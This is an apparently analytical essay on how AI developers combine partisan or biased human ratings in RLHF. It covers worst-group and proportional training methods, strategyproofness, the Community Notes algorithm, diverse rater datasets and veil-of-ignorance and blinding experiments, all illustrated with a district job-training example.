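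MaxMin-RLHF sorts raters into clusters by their votes and trains a reward model for each cluster. Each training step updates the policy to raise the average reward of whichever cluster has the lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 simulating two groups of raters who wanted different kinds of answers. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the figures were 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority.

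They then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, judging them by each group's taste. The model trained on the ten-to-one data won 55 percent of the time for the majority and 45 percent for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 percent for the majority and 60 percent for the minority. The test had only 50 prompts, so the small gain for the majority could easily be chance, but the method showed no sign of helping one group while harming the other.

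That is partly because tastes can be compatible. In an earlier test, the majority wanted positive movie reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Preferences can't all be met when raters each want 60 of 100 places for their own district.

Maximizing the lowest reward also requires a way to compare rewards between groups, which preference votes don't provide. Suppose A raters favor the A answer by 1 and B raters favor the B answer by 0.5, and ignore the penalty for leaving the reference model. If each group's less favored answer counts as zero, the method chooses the A answer a third of the time. B raters gain less when their answer is chosen, so it must be chosen more often for their average reward to match that of A raters. If zero is instead halfway between the two answers, which fits the votes equally well, the method chooses each answer half the time.

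In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead compare how badly the policy predicts each group's votes. Their method extends DPO by multiplying each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with this error, then training on the reweighted votes. For simple cases, such as training only a model's last layer, they prove that the policy averaged over $T$ training steps approaches the best possible result for the worst-predicted group, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

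When two groups prefer different answers and the prompt doesn't reveal the rater's group, this rule keeps the learned gap at exactly zero, however strongly each group leans. At zero, the policy's predictions are equally bad for both groups, and any move toward one group's favorite increases the other's error. The table compares the rule with ordinary training and equal weights.

| What is true | Right gap | 70/30 votes, unweighted | Equal weights | Worst group first |
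|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers; A leans to A by 1, B to B by 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal answers; A leans to A by 1, B to B by 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Equal answers; both lean to A, by 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| A answer better by 0.9; each leans to its own by 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 0 |

In the second row, the rule removes a bias that remains under equal weights. In the third, both groups lean in the same direction, and the rule can't reduce the bias below the smaller lean. The last row is the most worrying, because the rule discards a real difference in quality when one group's favoritism is larger than that difference.

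Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so their model can learn a different answer for each group. They tested this with a small Google model on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved accuracy for the country where it was lowest and narrowed the differences between countries. It raised the weights of two countries whose answers the model already predicted poorly. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Both had more data than India or China, so weighting by sample size would have missed the problem.

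Giving each group its own answer works better for survey questions than for dividing a shared budget. A chatbot that tells A residents to give A 60 places and B residents to give B 60 pleases both groups but doesn't settle how to divide the places. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that focusing on the worst group may lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances the worst group's performance against the average.

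### Giving each camp its share

Another approach is to show each camp's favorite answer in proportion to the camp's size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from random dictatorship, a rule that picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favorite answer. This rule is perfectly proportional, but a developer can't apply it with pairwise votes alone, because pools of raters with different favorites can produce identical votes.

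Their method uses an upper limit instead. If an answer wins only 45 percent of the votes against some rival, then at most 45 percent of people can rank it first. The method finds each answer's worst result, $u_i$, and chooses that answer with probability

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Suppose 45 percent of people most want the A answer, 35 percent the B answer and 20 percent an even split, which is everyone else's second choice. Those who most want the even split are divided equally between A and B. In head-to-head comparisons, the lowest support is 45 percent for A and 35 percent for B, both against the even split, and 55 percent for the even split, against A. The policy chooses each answer in proportion to these figures, which total 135, so it chooses A 33 percent of the time, B 26 percent and the even split 41 percent. If an answer's fair share is the percentage of people who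 most want it, A and B each receive about three-quarters of their fair share and the even split receives about twice its own.

With only two answers, the method gives each one with a probability equal to its share of the vote. In the 70/30 pool, where A gets 59 percent of the vote, the model would give the A answer 59 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent under ordinary training at $\beta = 0.1$. The guarantee weakens with more answers. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ answers, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share. They also prove that no proportional method can always choose an answer that beats every other one when one exists.

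In their tests, more proportional results came with a lower win rate. In one, based on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, ordinary RLHF picked movies that won 78 percent of votes against a random alternative, but it never picked some groups' favorites. The most proportional version of the new method won only 60 percent, but it gave even the worst-served group about half its proportional share. The drop was much smaller in a test with a language model and groups that preferred different styles, where the worst-served group's figure rose from 38 percent under DPO to 50 percent and the win rate fell by less than a point.

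Proportionality is attractive when raters disagree about taste, but it is harder to defend when a group's favorite answer is false or unfair, because the policy would still give that answer to some users. The method also passes on favoritism in proportion to the number of people who show it, though it stops training from exaggerating that favoritism.

### Exaggerated ratings

Once raters know how a developer combines their votes, they may stop reporting what they think. If the A raters in the 70/30 pool chose the A answer every time while the B raters stayed honest, the learned gap would rise from 0.37 to 1.27.

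Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of how a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one rater values only help for A and the other values only help for B. One answer provides half a unit of each, and another provides three-quarters of a unit for A and nothing for B. If both raters report honestly, their scores add up to 1 for the balanced answer and 0.75 for the one-sided answer, so the balanced answer wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike help for B as much as they like help for A, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the one-sided answer wins and the first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

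A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor an established method that maximizes total satisfaction is strategyproof. But in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total satisfaction with $k$ raters, or 1 percent with 100 raters. The proof of this limit relies on a classic result that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

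They avoid this limit by adding assumptions, mainly that a policy can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median across raters, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The median is less sensitive to exaggeration than the average. If five raters lean toward A by 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, the average is 0.2 and the median is 1. If one of the A supporters instead claims a lean of 10, the average rises to 2 but the median stays at 1.

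A median is a poor remedy for favoritism, as the same example shows. In the 70/30 pool, the median lean is 1, so the method would give the A answer a larger lead than the 0.37 from ordinary training. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method approaches the best policy as raters and data increase, but their proof relies on the median approaching the average. In a pool of two opposed camps, hiring more raters leaves the median at 1 and the average at 0.4. The independence assumption is also doubtful here, because A and B compete for the same places.

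### Agreement across camps: Community Notes

The social network X already combines partisan ratings on a large scale. Its Community Notes program, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm then selects which notes to publish.

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found strong partisanship among the program's early contributors, who were more likely to judge posts by political opponents negatively and to call opponents' notes unhelpful. But when professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the posts that contributors had flagged as misleading, at least one fact-checker agreed in 86 percent of cases, according to MIT Sloan. Partisans may therefore choose their targets unfairly and still be right about most of them. Martel considers partisanship a useful incentive because it motivates people to check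 facts.

*Birdwatch* (2022), by Wojcik and colleagues, introduced the algorithm. It predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The positions of the rater and the note on a single ideological scale are $f_u$ and $f_n$, which the algorithm infers from who agrees with whom. A rating that matches the rater's ideology counts mainly toward $f_u f_n$, so a note gets a high $i_n$ only when raters at both ends like it. X publishes a note as helpful if $i_n$ reaches 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

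Suppose 70 percent of raters sit at +1 on the scale and 30 percent at −1. The +1 group rates a divisive note 1.0 and the −1 group rates it 0.2, while both groups rate a second note 0.7. A simple average ranks the divisive note first, 0.76 to 0.70. If we ignore $\mu$ and differences in raters' generosity, the formula gives the divisive note a helpfulness of 0.6 and a lean of 0.4, so the second note ranks first with a helpfulness of 0.7.

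This assumes that the algorithm puts the neutral point midway between the camps. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that it generally doesn't. If a note's quality is unrelated to its lean, the algorithm's neutral point is in effect somewhere between true neutrality and the average rater's position, which is 0.4 in this pool. A neutral point of 0.2 would raise the divisive note's score to 0.68, still in second place, but a neutral point of 0.4 would raise it to 0.76, the same as its simple average. The algorithm therefore ranks notes reliably by quality only if the average rater is neutral.

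How far the neutral point moves depends on how heavily the model penalizes large values of each term. X penalizes the helpfulness term five times as heavily as the ideology term, which should keep the point closer to true neutrality than equal penalties would. Gamba and colleagues describe setting such penalties as a choice about whose preferences define quality.

Gamba and colleagues also prove that no other method could do better with ratings alone, and they suggest adding outside evidence, such as experts' judgments or whether a note cites sources. Ferrara and colleagues found the same obstacle in preference votes.

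Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When 2,000 unpolarized raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. When each rater saw only a small fraction of the notes, which is more realistic, it failed to publish more than 40 percent under every condition tested. The failures increased when raters mostly rated notes from their own side, which is in-group bias in choosing what to rate rather than in how harshly to rate it. When about 12 percent of raters were dishonest and consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes.

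In practice, few notes are published. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 8.3 percent of notes submitted up to January 2025 reached helpful status, after an average of 26 hours. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that 10.1 percent of health-related notes did. Bias is one reason, and a shortage of ratings is another. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that people write as many notes about hard-to-check claims as about easy ones, but those notes attract fewer ratings. The shortage is growing. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions rose 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 percent, so the total number of ratings hardly changed.

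Slow publication makes the notes less effective. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) concludes from earlier research that notes generally reduce engagement with misleading posts, but that the effect depends heavily on timing. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites an analysis that found no significant drop in engagement after the program's full launch, probably because the notes arrived too late.

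A developer could score chatbot answers in the same way, which would favor the kind of balanced answer that both sides approved of in PARETO. But the method needs many overlapping ratings. The Community Notes that *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analyzed had about 93 ratings each on average, while MultiPref had four raters per pair. X can also leave a post without a note when the camps disagree, but a chatbot has to answer the question about the course.

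Requiring agreement across camps guards only against biases that the camps don't share. X's algorithm uses a single ideological dimension to avoid overfitting, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). If American liberals and conservatives both favored answers that benefit Americans over foreigners, the algorithm would count their agreement as a sign of quality.

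## More varied rater pools

Weighting changes how much the existing raters count, but it can't add knowledge that none of them have. If no rater lives in district B, nobody can point out that B's only other training center has closed. Recruiting raters from other groups can also counter a bias that the current groups share, which weighting can't remove. If A and B raters both favor an answer, raters from a third district who lean against it could bring the vote to an even split, although the votes still wouldn't show whether an even split is right. The new raters are no more impartial than the existing ones, and a developer who recruits them is hoping that their loyalties are different.

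### Three datasets built for variety

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. They matched their British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 further studies in other countries. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had Americans judge whether chatbot conversations were safe. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity, so that a difference between age groups wouldn't be mistaken for a racial one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers, mostly in languages other than English.

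| Dataset | Raters | Material | Who judged the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, from 75 countries | 8,011 conversations | Usually one person, who also wrote the prompt |
| DICES-350 | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 350 conversations | Everyone |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, from five countries | 233,319 comparisons | At least ten people on 2,582 prompts |

The crossed comparison that reveals favoritism needs raters from both groups to judge the same answers. DICES and part of Community Alignment make that possible.

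In PRISM, the ranking of the models depended on whose ratings were counted. One small model, Mistral-7B, rose seven places among participants in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants were very noisy.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated the effect of leaving people out. They drew random panels of Americans, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. The models chosen by all-male panels suited the American sample as a whole less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. The models chosen by all-white panels appeared to suit it slightly better, but they left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model was a participant's favorite only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others. The simulation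 tests how a panel's make-up affects the choice among finished models, not how it affects training.

In DICES, the crowd's majority label differed from an expert's on 34 percent of the conversations. In most of these cases (30 percent of all conversations), the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The experts also write the safety guidelines, so they may have applied the company's policy more strictly. But a majority vote can also discard a warning from people a developer recruited for their perspective. If all 23 Black raters among the 104 flagged a conversation and nobody else did, the majority label would still be "safe".

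Varied raters also help little if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and found that people within each country differed widely, for example on traditional versus secular values. When 21 models answered the same everyday prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and toward self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one 15 percent of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent.

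They then trained models toward each kind of value, using an AI judge in place of human raters. With the usual answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. With the more diverse answers, they won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. In the job-training example, if all four answers favor district A, recruiting more raters from district B only means that more people choose the least bad option.

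### Training on one group's feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* tests how a group's ratings affect a model trained on them. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 people each rated five answers that an unfiltered chatbot had given to gender-related prompts. The researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They repeated each comparison on seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

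Training on women's feedback made the models 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Answers scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness when the models were trained on feedback from liberals rather than conservatives, or from white rather than Black participants.

Differences in strictness might explain this. Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, and a model has less contrast to learn from when a rater scores most answers highly. The researchers didn't sort the answers by whom they would benefit, so the results aren't evidence of favoritism.

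How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points, and training on averages cut it by 23. Training on majority votes cut it by only 16. A majority vote can erase a single rater's concern, which would still shift an average. Keeping only the unanimous ratings cut toxicity by 4 points, probably in part because raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers, which left little data.

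### How much a rater's group explains

If groups judge differently, knowing a rater's group should help predict their ratings. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named for the mistake of inferring what one person will do from their group's average, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would label online comments for toxicity. The model had a separate component for each rater. Adding a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation didn't significantly improve its predictions, and sorting people into random groups worked just as well. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuned large language models. Including raters' demographics didn't significantly improve predictions, but training on a person's own ratings did.

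Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion, partly from the same toxicity data. Their model represents each rater by a combination of attributes, including politics, education, age and race. On hate speech, it had an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate component for each rater. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) They argue that such components can't learn much from only about 20 labels per person, and that this explains why Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit.

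The benefit of using demographics looks smaller when compared with a better baseline. The simplest model, which has no information about the raters, scored 0.415 on hate speech with one text encoder but 0.702 with another. If each method uses its best encoder, the advantage from demographics is about 0.02 for hate speech and 0.03 for toxicity.

A detailed profile can also identify a single rater. If a dataset has only one conservative Asian woman over 65 with a doctorate, a model that learns from her profile is learning about her rather than a group. Shuffling whole profiles among the raters would show how much of the gain comes from recognizing individuals.

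Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) had far more data per person in *Learning Moral Diversity*. Their 23 raters labeled the moral values in an average of more than 5,000 tweets each, and modeling each rater separately raised the F1 score from 0.626 to 0.728. I suspect demographics are mainly useful as a first guess about someone when a developer has few of that person's ratings.

Even if a rater's group explains very little on average, favoritism can be strong on the few items where groups' interests conflict. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 preference pairs divide something between A and B, and a pool drawn equally from both districts leans by 1 toward its own side on those pairs. A model without the rater's district predicts 50 percent of the votes on those 20 pairs correctly, and a model given the district predicts 73 percent. Over all 1,000 pairs, accuracy improves by less than half a percentage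 point. Scores in the toxicity experiment varied by about that much or more between runs, so a similar test could easily miss the effect. Yet those 20 pairs may be most of the reward model's training data about A and B.

Recruiting B raters won't reveal much if the items they compare have nothing to do with their group. Both sides of the dispute allow for this. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the texts concern the raters' own groups. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that crowd workers usually get random items, so they may see few attacks on their own group. They recommend giving everyone a shared set of disputed cases.

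### The largest group, matched worst

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) asked whose judgments existing models resemble. They prompted four small Llama and Qwen models to label harmful posts, and built a profile of each model from its "ghost predictions", the labels that no human rater had chosen. They then compared each profile with those of the raters in one dataset and calculated what share of each demographic group was among the closest quarter of raters. By chance, that share would be about 25 percent.

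When the model profiles came from three other datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest figure, at 21 to 22 percent, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest, at 28 to 29 percent. The men were also the largest group, with 169 raters. Lai and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text contains too little from sub-Saharan Africa. If so, adding raters alone would not fix the mismatch.

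They didn't test that explanation, and the gap is only about one standard error. A share of 21.5 percent is about 36 of the 169 men, and chance would give 42. The pattern also changed when the model profiles came from the same dataset as the raters, with 13 percent of the group close to one model and 27 percent close to another. More importantly, nobody trained these models on the raters' labels, so the number of raters couldn't have influenced them. Having many raters from a group doesn't mean that existing models share its views, but the study doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on those raters' votes.

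*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) provides a reason not to fill gaps in a rater pool with simulated people. It compared 23 open models with 971 human raters on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without demographic instructions, the models best matched white, college-educated raters. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as members of a minority group tended to move their ratings further from that group's real ones, most strongly for offensiveness.

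### Choosing the panel openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to use a varied pool without averaging all its ratings together. The researchers train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new text. A developer then specifies a panel, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The software draws raters who fit the description, predicts each one's label, and repeats this with other draws to reach an overall result. The developer can change the panel without collecting new ratings, see how its members split, and find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the result.

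In a test, 18 moderators of online communities chose panels to judge whether comments were toxic. Their panels had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, and using these panels changed 14 percent of the classifications. The method also predicted individual raters' scores with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

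The changed classifications weren't necessarily better, and a panel can only draw on the raters who were recruited. Orlikowski and colleagues used a sample of the same data in which 23 of the 5,002 raters were non-binary. Giving non-binary raters more seats on the panel means consulting the same few people repeatedly, which reduces precision, as heavy weighting always does.

Jurors keep their loyalties, so a panel of eight A residents and four B residents would still tend to favor A, though the developer would have to state the panel's makeup openly. A better option might be to exclude interested parties, as courts do, and draw all 12 jurors from a third district. Gordon and colleagues designed their method for classifying comments, so using it to train a chatbot would need its own test.

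### Balanced pools that still lean

A pool can become more varied without becoming fairer. Suppose 50 raters from district A and 50 from district B each lean by 1 toward their own district, so an answer favoring A ties with an equally good one favoring B. The developer then adds 50 raters from district C, many of whom work in A and lean toward it by 0.5. All three districts now have equal numbers of raters, but the A answer gets 54 percent of the vote, and a policy trained on that vote at $\beta = 0.1$ would choose it 84 percent of the time. The effect of adding raters depends on how they lean on the question in dispute, which their age, race or address may not reveal.

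Adding different raters helps when they know something the others don't, or when their biases offset those already in the pool. But a pool with offsetting biases can look impartial. The original 100 raters produce the same 50 percent as 100 people who don't care which district gets the places, although the original raters' opposing biases would shrink a better answer's lead. A developer who recorded each rater's district can tell the two pools apart, because the interaction is 2 in the original pool and zero in the indifferent one.

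## Impartiality instructions, blinding and the veil of ignorance

A developer can also keep the same raters and try to change how they judge. The simplest way is to tell them to be fair. Blinding hides who benefits, for example by replacing "district A" and "district B" with "one district" and "the other". The veil of ignorance, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, hides the rater's own position. Raters choose a rule before they learn which district they will live in, or while imagining that they don't know.

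An instruction to be impartial works only if raters can notice their favoritism and want to correct it. Blinding requires neither, but it fails if the text reveals who would benefit. The veil of ignorance relies on self-interest, because someone who could end up in either district has reason to care about both.

### Telling people to be fair

An instruction to be impartial is clearly not enough by itself to eliminate favoritism. Freeski judges gave compatriots higher scores even though their rules require impartiality between nations. The rules may have reduced a larger bias, but there were no judges without such rules to compare them with.

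People's idea of what is fair can also favor their own group. In PARETO, each side rated the answer that argued its own position as the fairest. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study of how China and the United States should share the cost of slowing climate change. Chinese participants thought the United States should pay much more than half, while American participants thought it should pay only somewhat more than half. Telling either group to be fair might only have made them more confident in their answer.

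Learning about a specific bias may have more effect than a general appeal to be impartial. In May 2007, American newspapers and sports broadcasters widely reported Price and Wolfers' finding of racial bias among basketball referees. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, compared the seasons before and after that publicity. The table shows how many more fouls a crew called on a player when none of its referees shared the player's race than when all of them did.

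| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The bias seems to have disappeared, but the last estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error allows a remaining bias of about 0.17, almost as large as in the original study. The drop from 2003–2006 is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

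Pope and colleagues looked for changes in the league that could explain the drop. Eleven of 66 regular referees left or worked much less, but they had been no more biased than the others, and the new referees were no less biased. The share of racially mixed crews hardly changed. League administrators said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. In the working paper, Pope and colleagues conclude that referees probably corrected themselves. The published version (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) is more cautious and adds that players may have adjusted or the league may have pressured referees.

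After vote-trading scandals, figure skating's governing body hid which judge had given which mark, partly so that judges couldn't check whether colleagues had voted as agreed. This also made the judges harder to scrutinize. Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly after the reforms.

Both results are before-and-after comparisons within one sport, so other changes could explain them. Together, they are still consistent with officials restraining their favoritism when outsiders can see it. People who rate AI outputs are usually anonymous, and a sentence about fairness in their guidelines puts much less pressure on them than national news coverage put on referees. A developer could tell each rater how far their votes lean compared with other people's, but Pope and colleagues leave open whether private feedback would work as well as public exposure.

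### Choosing a rule before knowing one's place

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a real veil, under which people didn't know how their choice would affect them. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies at DeepMind. Each participant was grouped with three computer-controlled players, although in most of the studies participants believed these were people. Each of the four harvested trees in a separate field to earn a bonus. Some fields were dense with trees and others sparse.

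Participants chose the rule for an AI assistant that could add to their group's harvest. Under one rule, the assistant harvested for whichever players began the round at the greatest disadvantage. Under the other, "Collect as many trees as possible", it went to the densest fields. Participants in the control group knew which field they had when they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterward.

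The table gives the odds of choosing to help the worst-off behind the veil, divided by the odds in the control group.

| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described in words and charts | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 891 | Played in real time with an avatar | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
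| 5 | 235 | Rules labeled "Principle A" and "Principle B" | Not significant | |

If half the control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent did so behind the veil. The two large studies are the better guide, because the small ones produced very wide intervals.

In study 5, participants saw charts of who would get what, but no description of either rule. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to start the moral reasoning that the veil encourages. The sample may also have been too small. Judging by the intervals in studies 1 and 4, a study of that size could easily miss an effect as large as those in studies 2 and 3. Gabriel and McKee (2023) overstate the result of study 5 in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for general readers, when they write that the pattern appeared in all five versions.

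A selfish participant who didn't know their field and didn't mind risk should have chosen the largest total harvest, which also gives the highest average. People who chose to help the worst-off could have been guarding against a bad field, but attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil in study 1. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 percent. That figure probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fair" is a natural way to describe helping the disadvantaged.

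The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The most telling cases are people who had gained from their rule but would now lose from it. In study 2, among those who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66 percent of the veil group kept the rule, compared with 30 percent of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest total, 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the control group kept it. Participants behind the veil also kept their choices more often in studies 1 and 3, but there was no detectable difference in studies 4 and 5.

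The veil may not have strengthened anyone's commitment to the rule. Suppose half of all participants always want to help the worst-off, and the other half choose whatever pays them most. In the control group, everyone with a sparse field chooses to help the worst-off, and half of them abandon that rule when they move to a dense field. Behind the veil, the money-seekers choose the largest total, so only the sincere participants choose to help the worst-off, and they all keep the rule. The share who keep it rises from 50 to 100 percent, though nobody's values have changed. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping the rule.

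Even if selection explains the difference, a veil of ignorance would still help separate convictions from self-interest. But Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules, neither of which gave everyone equal help, and people may judge particular answers differently from general rules. The assistant followed preset behavior, and nobody trained a model on the choices. The participants also had no loyalty to their fields, so the studies test self-interest rather than favoritism toward a group.

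Although a developer can't make residents forget which district they live in, it could ask them to choose a rule for dividing future course places before anyone knows which district will have the higher unemployment. Residents then wouldn't know who stands to gain from each rule, though they might begin to guess.

### Imagining a place one doesn't have

People who already belong to a group can only imagine being behind the veil of ignorance. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, developed an exercise to help them do this. In one dilemma, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first imagined an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would selfishly want. They then judged the dilemma without the veil. They were more willing to approve of saving the five than people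 who had not done the exercise. The exercise also made people more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

The exercise involves both arithmetic and imagining other people's positions, and either could have caused the change. To test which did, the researchers used a scenario in which a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, as impartiality requires, and another imagined a 9 in 10 chance. The first group was more willing to approve of saving the nine, even though both groups had done similar arithmetic.

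Huang, Bernhard and colleagues used the exercise on a conflict between age groups. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and either would live to 80 if saved. The larger of two experiments asked whether it was acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. These percentages said yes:

| Participant's age | No exercise | After the veil exercise |
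|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Without the exercise, the log-odds of the youngest and oldest groups differed by 1.37, slightly more than the interaction of 1.25 between A and B raters in the original job-training example. After the exercise, the difference was about zero. Of the results here, this one comes closest to showing that an instruction can remove a group difference, though older participants may have been thinking of themselves as much as of their age group.

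The table excludes people who failed a comprehension check. The veil group had an extra check, and 45 percent of its members failed at least one check, compared with 13 percent of the control group. Only 37 of the 74 oldest participants in the veil group passed. With everyone included, 55 percent of the oldest said yes after the exercise, and the difference in log-odds fell from 1.32 to 0.33. The exercise still helped, but a developer who used it with ordinary raters should expect many to misunderstand it.

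The change was also almost entirely among older participants, who came to agree with the younger ones. The exercise stated that the younger patient stood to gain 55 years and the older one 15, so some participants may have responded to that argument more than to the veil.

The probabilities that raters imagine can determine which answer they prefer. Suppose again that 7,000 people in A and 3,000 in B could use the course. If a rater imagines being any of the 10,000 with equal probability, both answers give a 1 percent chance of a place. If the rater instead imagines a 50 percent chance of living in each district, the chance of a place is 1.10 percent under the answer that gives A 60 places and 1.29 percent under the one that gives B 60. An exercise worded this second way would favor B because it weights the districts equally, which gives each resident of the smaller district more influence.

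People may abandon impartial choices once they know their own role. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, gave 239 Italians a scenario in which a self-driving car was about to hit pedestrians. Participants chose among three maneuvers, first without knowing whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian, and then knowing their role. In the last choice they made without knowing, 52 percent chose the maneuver that saved the most people. Once they knew their roles, 72 percent of the pedestrians chose it, but only 28 percent of the passengers, whom it would almost certainly kill.

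A smaller follow-up with 76 people presented the scenarios in random order, and people again protected themselves. In the first experiment, people behind the veil chose differently depending on whether the options named each person's role, but this difference did not appear in the follow-up. An instruction's effect could likewise depend on what raters have just read.

The carryover may have been stronger in Huang, Greene and Bazerman's study because their participants went on to judge what should happen to other people, whereas Bruno and colleagues' participants were choosing whether they themselves would live. A rater with no stake in the job-training course is more like the first group, so the exercise is more likely to reduce bias from loyalty to a district than bias from hoping for a place on the course.

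### Hiding who benefits

Blinding doesn't depend on raters' good intentions. At Maastricht, removing names from exams took away the information graders had used to favor students of their own nationality. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) reviews other examples. Orchestras that had musicians audition behind a screen hired more women. In one machine-learning study, masking names and pronouns in the training text made a program fairer without reducing its overall performance.

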